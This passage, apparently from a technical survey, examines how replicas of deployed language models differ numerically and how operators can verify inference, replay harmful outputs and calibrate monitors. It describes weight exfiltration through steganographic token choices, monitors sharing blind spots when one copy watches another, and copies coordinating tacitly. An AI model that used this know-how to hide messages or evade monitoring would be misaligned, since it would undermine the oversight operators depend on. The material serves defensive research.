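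These objections are valid for greedy decoding, but not for exact arithmetic combined with random sampling. vLLM's example of its batch-invariant mode uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed. An evaluator can sample answers to the same prompt with 300 different seeds, then replay the one that caused harm. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 answers sampled at temperature 1, and all matched bit for bit, even in different batches. Numerical noise is a poor substitute for sampling because it mostly affects near-ties and would almost never reveal the 1% of harmful answers in the example.

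Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and they accept that exact repeats are valuable for debugging and some audits. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether exact repeats are worth the extra computing time. If exact arithmetic takes 1.5 times as long, an evaluator can collect either 300 replayable samples or 450 ordinary ones in the same time. The larger sample gives a better estimate of how often a model fails, while replayable samples are more useful for finding out why a particular answer went wrong.

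Making replicas compute identical results can make attacks more reliable. If a service uses greedy decoding or lets users fix the seed, a jailbreak that works once will keep working on every replica with the same set-up. If the service picks a new, private seed for each request, the attacker still faces random variation, and the operator can still replay the answer.

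## Checking after the fact what a copy computed

An operator can check an old answer by recomputing it on a trusted copy. If replicas don't compute identical results, a few tokens may differ even when nothing went wrong, so the operator must decide whether the differences are too large for ordinary rounding to explain.

### Telling noise from a real deviation

Karvonen and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. A provider runs the model, and a verifier with a trusted copy checks the answers. The provider and verifier, which can belong to the same company, agree on a specification that covers the weights, number format, sampling settings and random seed. Using 4-bit weights or the wrong temperature, for example, could violate it.

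To set a threshold for acceptable differences, the verifier first measures how much honest runs differ from the trusted copy. With a lower threshold, the verifier catches smaller deviations but raises more false alarms about healthy replicas.

### Token-DiFR step by step

Token-DiFR, the main method Karvonen and colleagues propose, relies on a shared seed, which almost fully determines the sampler's choices. It suits programs such as vLLM, which sample by adding seeded noise to the logits.

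1. The provider supplies the prompt, the answer and the seed.
2. The verifier runs the trusted model once over the prompt and answer together, which gives the logits at every position. This processes three to five times as many tokens per second as writing the answer. Because the verifier always uses the provider's text as context, one mismatch doesn't spoil later comparisons.
3. The verifier recreates the noise from the seed and adds it to the logits. It is called Gumbel noise, after the distribution it follows.
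4. At each position, the verifier measures how far the provider's token falls behind the verifier's own choice.
5. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the threshold.

If z(i) is the verifier's logit for token i, g(i) is the noise and T is the temperature, then

total(i) = z(i) + T × g(i)

gap = highest total − total of the provider's token

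Here is an example at T = 1, using three of the customer-support agent's options from earlier.

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Gap if the provider reports this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | 2.50 | 0.10 | 2.60 | 0 |
| escalate case | 1.35 | 1.20 | 2.55 | 0.05 |
| ask for clarification | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 1.90 |

The verifier would choose "look up order". Rounding could easily explain "escalate case", but it is much less likely to explain a gap of 1.90. Without the seed, "ask for clarification" would look normal, since the model gives it a probability of about 14%.

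### How many tokens the test needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens usually matched the verifier's choice. Copies with 4-bit weights still matched on 92 to 93% of tokens, so one short answer provides little evidence and the verifier has to combine results from many tokens.

They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from a deviating server scores higher than a batch from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With 300 tokens, the AUC for 4-bit weights was above 0.999. It was 0.98 on a stricter version that counts only performance with false alarms below 1%. The table gives the stricter figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check.

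| Deviation | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FP8 cache | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 in place of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average gap is a poor way to find rare errors. In one simulated bug, the sampler chose at random between the model's top two tokens at 1% of positions. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging all the gaps failed to detect the bug, but a score based only on the most extreme gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Since the gaps are already available, a verifier can calculate several such scores with little extra compute.

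At temperature 0 there is no sampling noise, so an outsider can test a public service without knowing its seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this method to check five services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of a 16-bit copy, and Silicon Flow's resembled those of the 8-bit copy it advertised. The other three services diverged more, but two of them used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high divergence score shows that a service ran something different, which may not be worse. A dishonest provider could also pass the test by running the proper model only for requests at temperature 0.

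### Why mixed chips hide small deviations

The table compares several ways of running Qwen3-30B-A3B with a verifier that used one NVIDIA H200 chip and vLLM.

| How the server ran the model | Followed the specification? | Tokens that matched | Average gap | Gap exceeded by 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same set-up as the verifier | Yes | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Four A100 chips | Yes | 98% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
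| One A100 chip | Yes | 97% | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| H200 with FP8 cache | No | 96% | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| H200 with Hugging Face software | Yes | 95% | 0.06 | 2.26 |
| H200 with 4-bit weights | No | 93% | 0.05 | 1.35 |

The honest copy on one A100 looked much like the copy with an FP8 cache. The honest copy on Hugging Face's software had a larger average gap than the copy with 4-bit weights. To accept all the honest set-ups, a verifier has to put the threshold above their scores, so a small deviation can pass unnoticed.

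When the verifier accepted only its own set-up, it detected both the FP8 cache and the small temperature change within a few thousand tokens. When it also accepted A100 chips and models split across four chips, the temperature change became undetectable. When it accepted Hugging Face's software as well, the FP8 cache became hard to detect.

The two smaller models matched on about 99% of tokens in every honest set-up, so accepting more types of chip made almost no difference to them. Karvonen and colleagues don't know whether the larger model varied more because of its expert routing or because of how the software runs it. An operator who records which type of chip produced each answer could avoid much of the problem by keeping a separate threshold for each type.

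### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

Tokens are a coarse signal because two copies can compute noticeably different numbers and still choose the same token. Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, compares activations, the thousands of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The provider compresses them to a short list, often 8 or 32 numbers, by multiplying them by a random matrix that the verifier also knows. This compression roughly preserves distances, so the verifier can compute its own list and use the distance between the two lists to estimate how far apart the activations are. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly, compared with about 1,000 for Token-DiFR.

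TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares only the largest activations, because rounding affects small values most. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, storing them as the coefficients of a polynomial in 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the values and accepts the record if they are close enough. In Ong and colleagues' tests, which changed the model, prompt or number format, TOPLOC made no errors, and it tolerated different chips and attention routines. But Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC failed to detect quantization when it used its single threshold for all models. When they tuned it for each model, it worked well but needed more data than Activation-DiFR.

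*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC to check answers generated on outsiders' computers. Checking an answer was up to 100 times as fast as generating it. The project could also check only a random sample, since contributors who don't know which answers will be checked have a reason to compute all of them properly.

Activation fingerprints can't show that the model chose the text. A provider could write any answer, run it through the correct model afterwards and record valid fingerprints. The fingerprints would also miss accidental sampling errors. For example, Anthropic's top-k bug dropped the most likely token after the model had computed its probabilities, so the fingerprints would have matched. Token-DiFR could have caught the bug, because the chosen token would often have scored far below the verifier's choice.

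### Checks that need only text

Customers usually have no seeds or fingerprints. Model equality testing, the method from Gao and colleagues, needs only sampled answers from the service and from a trusted copy. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, then computes

distance = average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the trusted copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

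If both sets come from the same distribution, the distance should be close to zero. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, about three times in four. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services for Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost under a dollar.

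*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results. The same kind of test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time. The test can also raise false alarms, since answers from a reputable provider could look quite different from those of another copy of the same model, apparently because the serving software differed.

Karvonen and colleagues also discuss a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues. It ranks one answer from the service by probability against about 100 answers from a trusted copy. If the two copies are the same, every rank should be equally common. The test couldn't reliably detect 8-bit quantization.

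*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a cheaper approach, which compares how often a service and a reference give each possible one-word answer. An audit uses at most a few hundred output tokens. It doesn't need the model's weights, so it also works for closed models if the developer's own service can act as the reference. A provider might recognize published test prompts and send them to the genuine model, so the auditor should vary them.

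*From Models to Services* (2026) notes that customers with neither the weights nor a trusted service can only compare a closed model with its own past answers. This can reveal a change, but not whether the earlier copy was the right one.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it ran a particular calculation without revealing the model's weights. The provider first commits to the weights by publishing a code that would no longer match if they changed. *NanoZK* (2026) builds these proofs one layer at a time, to detect a provider that swaps the model or lowers its precision. Such proofs give a much stronger guarantee than a statistical test but require an enormous amount of computation. Ong and colleagues estimate that zkLLM, an earlier system, would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

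*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the work by auditing only a random sample of requests. Because it also has to allow for rounding, it compares the distances between the server's logits and those of the full-precision model.

The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What the verifier needs | What it can detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, seeds and sampling rule | Quantization and sampling errors | Recomputing thousands of tokens |
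| Activation-DiFR | Weights and stored fingerprints | Quantization, within about 20 tokens | Under 1 to 30 bytes per token |
| TOPLOC | Weights and stored fingerprints | A different model, prompt or number format | About 8 bytes per token |
| Model equality testing | Answers from the service and a trusted copy | Large changes, and quantization less reliably | About ten answers per prompt |
| Rank test | Weights and the service's answers | Larger changes than 8-bit quantization | About 100 trusted answers per prompt |
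| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider's proof | Any departure from the agreed calculation | Minutes of computing per token |

Token-DiFR is probably the best starting point for an operator checking its own fleet, because the operator already has the weights and can record the seeds. The method also checks the sampler as well as the model.

### Exact replay without special arithmetic

Batch-invariant routines make exact replay possible but may not be necessary for it. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran ordinary vLLM and Hugging Face software and got identical bits whenever conditions were the same, even on different cards of the same chip type. The exceptions were some models with integer weights, whose routines used atomic adds and so combined numbers in an unpredictable order.

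According to Cankaya, exact replay requires a record of the chip type, the weights as deployed, how the model was split across chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Of these, only the batch size changes constantly, and it can be recorded as one whole number per step. If the server mixes prompts and partly written answers in one batch, the log must also include their lengths. Replaying an FP8 system that shares one rounding scale across the batch would also require the other requests in that batch.

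The verifier doesn't need the same type of chip as the provider. Cankaya wrote a CPU program that imitates every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA GPU, and it exactly reproduced every number in the parts of Qwen3-4B tested in detail. The program is much slower than a GPU, but the verifier only has to recompute a small sample of answers. With 3,200 random checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching a provider that falsifies 0.1% of its records.

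### Room for hidden messages

The tolerance that protects honest servers from false alarms also creates a security risk. An attacker who controls a server might use ordinary-looking answers to smuggle out secrets, such as the model's weights. Hiding information in innocent-looking text is called steganography. If the verifier accepts either of two nearly tied tokens, the attacker's choice between them can carry one bit. In general,

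hidden bits ≤ sum over all positions of log2(number of tokens the verifier accepts)

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) used this formula to limit how much any attacker could send without being caught. With the seed fixed, rounding could change the choice of only about 2% of tokens. Without verification, each token could carry up to about 17 bits, because the vocabulary has around 150,000 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector cut this capacity by a factor of more than 200. They estimated that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of about one. The abstract gives a false alarm rate of 1% and the main text gives 0.01%, so it is unclear how often the detector would flag honest traffic.

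The leak rate grows with the size of the service. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, express the remaining capacity as about 0.1 bits per token. They consider a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, with an attacker who controls every answer. The attacker could send 40 million bits per second, or a terabyte in under three days. Exact replay could reduce the capacity almost to zero, because the verifier would no longer need to accept alternative tokens.

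The limits also depend on Rinberg and colleagues' assumptions that the attacker can't alter the logs or the verifier and can't predict which answers will be checked. The seeds must come from a trusted source, because an attacker who chose them could try many and send whichever valid answer carried the message.

### Investigating a harmful answer

Suppose a deployed model gives dangerous instructions that it refused to give in testing. To replay the answer, investigators need a record of:

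- the exact tokens of the prompt, including the system prompt, conversation history and tool results, and of the answer;
- the seed, temperature, other sampling settings and version of the sampling code;
- the weights and software versions on that server;
- the chip type, how the model was split across chips and the batch size at each step;
- which server and chips produced the answer.

Some services speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. Their logs must record what happened to each draft token. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing a short code called a cryptographic hash for every record, so that any later change to the record can be detected.

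If a healthy copy produces the same harmful answer from the same seed, a defect in the original server isn't needed to explain it, and other copies in the fleet could give the same answer to the same request. A trusted copy that shares a software bug with the original would reproduce the bug's effects, so investigators should also rerun the request with a different serving program.

If the replay fails, the size of the gap at the first mismatch matters. Suppose the server began with "Sure" and the verifier would have begun with "Sorry", with a gap of 0.02. Rounding could explain this refusal flip, and other replicas may well have refused. The mismatch would not be a sign of a fault or an attack, but it would still be a safety problem because the model was so close to complying.

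A large gap suggests that the server did something the log doesn't describe. It might have had quantized weights, a faulty chip or a sampler bug. The log might also be incomplete, or someone might have altered the answer. The gap doesn't show which of these happened, or whether anyone acted deliberately.

One suspicious token is also weak evidence. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 0.1% of correctly sampled Qwen3-30B-A3B tokens scored as maximally suspicious on their test. If such tokens occur independently, about 40% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one. They recommend treating these flags as a reason to investigate, not as proof of an attack.

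Investigators can learn more by recomputing other answers from the same server. A single 300-token answer may be enough to reveal 4-bit weights, but detecting an FP8 cache can take thousands of tokens. Grouping the answers by server, chip and time can also separate a lasting fault from a passing one. Rerunning the prompt on the suspect server is less informative. A faulty chip may fail only occasionally, so a correct answer now doesn't show that the server was working properly when it gave the harmful one.

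## Monitoring by and of copies that do not behave identically

Recomputing an old answer can help explain a harmful output, but only a monitor that runs alongside the model can stop one. Many monitors are models running as several replicas, so their scores can vary between replicas, and the model they watch varies too. When an operator uses one copy of a model to watch another, however, the main problem is that the two copies are so alike that they tend to miss the same things.

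### How a small score change becomes a different decision

Suppose a monitor scores each output from 0 to 1 and blocks anything at or above 0.70. If one replica of the monitor scores an output 0.699 and another scores the same output 0.701, the first lets it through and the second blocks it.

How often this happens depends on how many scores fall near the threshold. Suppose 1% of outputs score between 0.65 and 0.75, spread evenly. If a second replica scores everything 0.002 higher than the first, it blocks about 200 more outputs per million. If it scores everything 0.02 higher, perhaps because it stores its weights in fewer bits, it blocks about 2,000 more. All replicas are certain to make the same decision only if the score is further from the threshold than the largest difference between their scores.

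In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 small text classifiers on tasks such as recognizing sentiment or topic, then scored the same texts under different serving conditions. Changing the batch shape changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons in FP32, but in BF16 it moved a prediction's probability by up to 56.7 percentage points. Labels changed mostly where the top two classes were nearly tied.

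As with tokens, a large enough lead keeps the top label from changing, but the label's score can still cross an alarm threshold set away from the point where the label changes. If the score for "harmful" falls from 0.95 to 0.65, "harmful" is still the more likely of two labels, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.70 no longer raises an alarm.

Some of the larger effects came from the other texts in a batch. Serving software often pads short texts to the length of the longest one. In classifiers based on GPT-2, an older model, padding shifted every word's position number and changed about a fifth of the labels. Padding changed no labels in two newer models, Qwen3 and ModernBERT, so current monitors probably avoid the problem. When an INT8 system set one rounding scale for the whole batch, swapping the other texts changed up to 3.7% of the labels from one type of classifier.

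Moving a finished classifier to different hardware can also change its labels. Switching from full precision on a GPU to 8-bit arithmetic on a CPU changed about 0.3% of labels for the most stable design and 5.6% for the least stable, with 39% in the worst single case. None of these classifiers was a safety monitor, so the rates for monitors may differ.

### How consistently model judges score the same text

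Many monitors are language models, often called judges, that an operator instructs to grade text. With random sampling, a judge can give different verdicts on the same text. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each on the same texts. When the task was to pick the better of two conversations or call a tie, the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

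In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times, over 29 tasks. On average, 13.3% of one judge's verdicts and 13.9% of the other's differed from that judge's most common verdict. At temperature 0, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9%. Numerical noise may not explain all the remaining changes, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers and one judge tended to favour whichever came first. The answers in each pair were also close in quality, which makes changes more likely than when a monitor reads mostly harmless text.

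Setting the temperature to 0 makes some judgements almost perfectly repeatable but leaves others inconsistent. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times at each temperature, and the standard deviation of repeated scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that when a model marked physics essays out of 20 at temperature 0, only about 10% of the marks were identical across runs, and marks for the same essay varied by about 3.

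That study also compared two companies' services for the same model. They ranked the essays almost identically, but their average marks differed by about 2. With a fixed pass mark, a shift of that size would change which essays pass. Similarly, a threshold that suits one group of a monitor's replicas could be wrong for another. The marking also agreed poorly with human markers, so consistent ranking does not show that a judge is accurate.

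Average scores hide most of these changes. *ListQA* (2026) had a judge re-score 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Each model's average varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet 10% to 14% of the answers didn't get the same score every time. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) found that a judge of safety awareness was highly consistent over three rounds, but the paper appears to have compared each model's overall score, which wouldn't reveal changes in individual verdicts.

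Scoring each text several times reduces the noise. If r is the reliability of one score, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between texts, the reliability of an average of k scores is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), a single score from Gemini 2.5 Pro had a reliability of 0.748. The average of five scores had a reliability of 0.937, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Repeated sampling can also be more accurate than a deterministic judge. When Haldar and Hockenmaier tested whether models could judge the accuracy of summaries, the majority of three sampled verdicts from Qwen3-32B was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 79.2% for one verdict without sampling. The other two judges gained 3 points each.

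But repetition takes a lot of compute for a monitor that reads every output. Yagubyan estimated that it takes 11 verdicts on average to match the majority of 50 verdicts with 95% probability. Repetition on the same replica also can't correct a lasting shift, because every repeat would include the shift.

### Detectors that read internal activity

Some monitors read the watched model's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that developers train on activations from known examples. In its simplest form, it multiplies the list of activations x by a list of learned weights w and adds a constant:

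score = w · x + b

If a replica's activations differ by Δx, the score changes by w · Δx. Random differences in thousands of activations largely cancel out in this sum, but a lasting difference aligned with w would shift every score in the same direction.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes to detect spam or classify a text's sentiment from the activations of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri then varied the batch size and number format and counted how often a probe's classification of the same example changed between two runs.

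| Where the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all examples | Where the runs' texts matched | Where the texts diverged | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

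The probes' verdicts were much more stable than the models' outputs. Changing the batch size in BF16 changed 0.14% of verdicts at the end of the prompt, but it changed the model's first token for 2.1% of examples. In FP32, changing the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts. Most changes occurred because replicas wrote different text, which gave the probe different input.

Whether a changed verdict is a mistake depends on what the probe is for. In Khatri's tasks, the right label depends only on the prompt, so if the probe gives different verdicts on two runs of the same prompt, one of them is wrong. A misuse monitor scores the answer, so its scores should differ if one replica refuses and another complies.

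Nearly equal numbers of changes went in each direction (6,671 and 6,813 for the 20th token), so accuracy barely moved. Safety probes could be less stable than these, since they usually have to raise very few false alarms and handle harder cases. Khatri also used batches of at most 16, which is small for a busy service.

One configuration, Gemma-3-4B in FP16, failed completely. Its activations grew too large for the format, and most became "not a number", a special value for undefined results. In standard computer arithmetic, testing whether this value exceeds a threshold always returns false, so a simple monitor would raise no alarm. Operators should therefore make the monitor treat an undefined score as an alarm.

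### Detectors on quantized copies

*Silent Alarm* tested quantized weights, which Khatri did not, using a different kind of detector on six models in BF16, INT8 and INT4. The method takes each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, and translates them into the 100 words the model is most likely to use. It counts the words about refusal, risk and illegality, then calculates how often a harmful prompt gets a higher count than a harmless prompt with alarming wording. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

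INT8 changed this score by at most 0.011 in any model. At INT4, the score changed by at most 0.006 in four of the models, but fell from 0.895 to about 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B. It rose from 0.593 to about 0.679 in a Qwen model whose tendency to refuse had been deliberately removed, possibly because rounding undid part of that edit. Weaker recognition didn't lead to more harmful behaviour in Qwen3-1.7B, which gave harmful answers to 20.4% of the dangerous prompts in BF16 and 18.8% at INT4.

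These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a detector built for one copy works unchanged on another. *Silent Alarm* recalculates the translation from activations to words for each number format, whereas an operator might build a detector once and attach it to every replica. The score also measures only how well the detector ranks prompts. At INT4, Qwen3-8B's ranking score fell by just 0.006, but the ratio of danger words on harmful prompts to those on harmless prompts fell by about 13%. A fixed threshold could miss more cases after such a shift. *Silent Alarm* therefore advises against one universal cut-off and recommends calibrating against an approved reference model.

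*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) also found only a small drift. Its measure of how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's activations respond to harmful content fell from 5.67 to 5.42 standard deviations at INT4, the largest change for any concept it tested. None of these studies clearly reports the most useful test for a mixed fleet, which would train a probe on a 16-bit copy and apply it unchanged, with the same threshold, to a 4-bit copy.

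### When one copy watches another

Suppose one monitor misses a share p of harmful outputs and a second misses a share q. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

both miss = pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The first term is the share that both monitors would miss if they were independent, and the second is the extra overlap. If each monitor misses 10%, the square root is 0.09.

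| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.9% | 1% |

For two copies of one monitor, the share of harmful outputs that both miss can also be calculated from how often they disagree. If each copy misses a share p and they disagree on a share d, the first copy misses and the second catches half of the outputs they disagree on, so the share missed by both is p − d/2. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% would disagree on 18% of harmful outputs. If two copies that each miss 10% disagreed on only 0.14%, the rate Khatri found for BF16 batching at the end of the prompt, the share missed by both would be 9.93%, and ρ would be about 0.99. If they disagreed on 2.76%, the rate for the 20th token, the share missed by both would be 8.6%, and ρ would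 be about 0.85.

So numerical noise doesn't make a copy an independent check, but when an output scores close to the threshold, one copy's verdict no longer predicts another's with certainty.

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and about 0.44 for models from the same company. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 or rewording the prompt left the average between 0.39 and 0.40, while asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

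effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. People disagree on many of the questions, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings. But the effective number of independent judges was only 2.7 on the easiest questions and 2.0 on a separate test that compared pairs of answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. This matters for monitoring because a judge model that shares another model's mistake marks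 it as correct. The paper also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They did not measure how often one copy of a model overlooks another copy's harmful action, but exact copies should share more mistakes than these models did.

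*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) found that models rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears earlier in the conversation as their own work. In one coding test, the chance that a monitor rated a working program above a faulty one fell from 99% to 89% when the model wrote and rated the program in the same turn. The drop was much smaller or absent when another model had written the program, so a developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples it did not write could overestimate its accuracy and choose the wrong threshold.

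Showing the action to the model in a new conversation largely avoids this bias, even if the prompt says that the same model wrote it. A separate copy that sees only the transcript is therefore a better monitor than the working copy, but it still has the same blind spots, and adding more copies doesn't remove them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that monitors have to observe different things to overcome a shared blind spot, and that running them at different times doesn't help. Protocols for using an untrusted model under monitoring also rely on assumptions about how similar its copies are, so developers have to measure that similarity.

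### Setting thresholds for a mixed fleet

Operators should calibrate a monitor on the configurations they serve, including each number format, chip type and software version. The calibration should cover a range of batch sizes and text lengths, because Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching noise can disappear at some lengths. The examples should also include the watched model's own outputs, because of the bias that Khullar and colleagues found.

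An operator can measure how far replicas of the monitor differ by sending them all the same texts. The operator should count the individual decisions that change between replicas, since average accuracy can stay the same even when decisions change. If one replica consistently scores higher than the others, it needs repair or its own threshold, and recomputing some of its scores on a trusted copy can help find the cause. If the score differences between replicas average out to zero, their spread shows how much noise the threshold has to allow for.

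The operator can use that spread to set the width of a band around the threshold and have a person review outputs that score within it. Suppose 99.9% of the differences between replicas are smaller than 0.02. The operator could block outputs that score above 0.72, allow those below 0.68 and send the rest to reviewers. With the scores from the earlier example, people would review about 4,000 of every million outputs. To reduce the work, the monitor could first rescore borderline outputs on a reference configuration. Kasa and colleagues found that recomputing the 22% of predictions with the smallest margins caught all 44 label changes in a held-out test.

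A review band doesn't help when every copy confidently gives a harmful output a low score. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with two conventional classifiers, not language models, that rated the severity of 82,332 records of network traffic. Each was wrong on about 19 to 20% of the records, and both were wrong on 13.4%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8%. The correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.61. When the two disagreed, the system used the more severe rating. The classifiers agreed on 90.6% of the dangerous underestimates that remained. Making one classifier more accurate increased the correlation and left fewer disagreements to trigger a review.

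McDonnell and colleagues therefore also sent analysts the records that both classifiers called normal but without much confidence, which made up 6.8% of the total. If the analysts judged every one correctly, dangerous underestimates would fall from 2.2% to 1.7% of all records. An operator can look for harmful outputs that every copy confidently misses by having people, or a quite different kind of monitor, check a random sample of low-scoring outputs.

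## How often copies of a model make the same choice

Two copies of a monitor miss many of the same harmful outputs because they usually reach the same verdict on the same text. Copies that act as agents also tend to choose alike. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the probability that two independent requests to the same model produce the same choice. If one copy chooses option i with probability p_i and the other with probability q_i, then

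agreement rate = p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2 + …

With the probabilities from the customer-support example, two identical copies agree 76% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 47% at 1 and 32% at 2.

Random sampling causes all of that disagreement. Different prompts or roles can lower agreement further by changing the probability of each choice. Numerical differences between replicas also change these probabilities, but usually by very little. If rounding moves 0.1 percentage points of probability from "escalate case" to "look up order" on one copy, agreement at a temperature of 1 changes by only 0.04 percentage points. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so any disagreement on an identical prompt comes from differences in how the computation ran.

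The main experiments on copies' choices use random sampling, and none isolates the effect of numerical noise. *PriorProof* (2026) reports that a gpt-5-mini judge changed 17 of 100 decisions between two runs with identical settings, but it doesn't separate the effects of sampling and numerical noise. In Khatri's batch-size test, which comes closer to measuring numerical noise alone, about 2% of first tokens changed in BF16.

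### Matching and differing without communication

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a month, to 16 language models and 301 people. Some participants simply answered, while others tried to match an unseen partner's answer or to give a different one. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

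| Pair | Just answering | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of a model were much better than people at making the same choice and much worse at making different ones. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because asking two copies of a model is more like asking one person twice than asking two people. Pairs of different models are a fairer comparison, and under all three instructions they still agreed more often than people did.

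The models adapted their answers to the task. The share of answers that were 1 rose from 5.8% when they simply named a positive number to 78.8% when they tried to match. The number 1 served as a focal point, an option that stands out enough for players to converge on it without communicating. But some models hardly adapted. Gemma 3 27B gave matching answers 92 or 93% of the time under every instruction, including the instruction to differ.

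Ballestero and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature and the prompt. The lowest temperature raised agreement under all three instructions, and the highest lowered it. Giving the copies different personas based on the human participants also lowered agreement. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference, raising agreement by 1.7 points when the copies tried to match and lowering it by 2.0 points when they tried to differ.

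Models don't always find the same focal points as people. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models two sets of multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked simply to pick an answer, models agreed with each other more than people did. When trying to match each other's answers, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The main comparison pools seven models from three families, so it mostly measures agreement between different models. Agreement was substantially higher within a single family.

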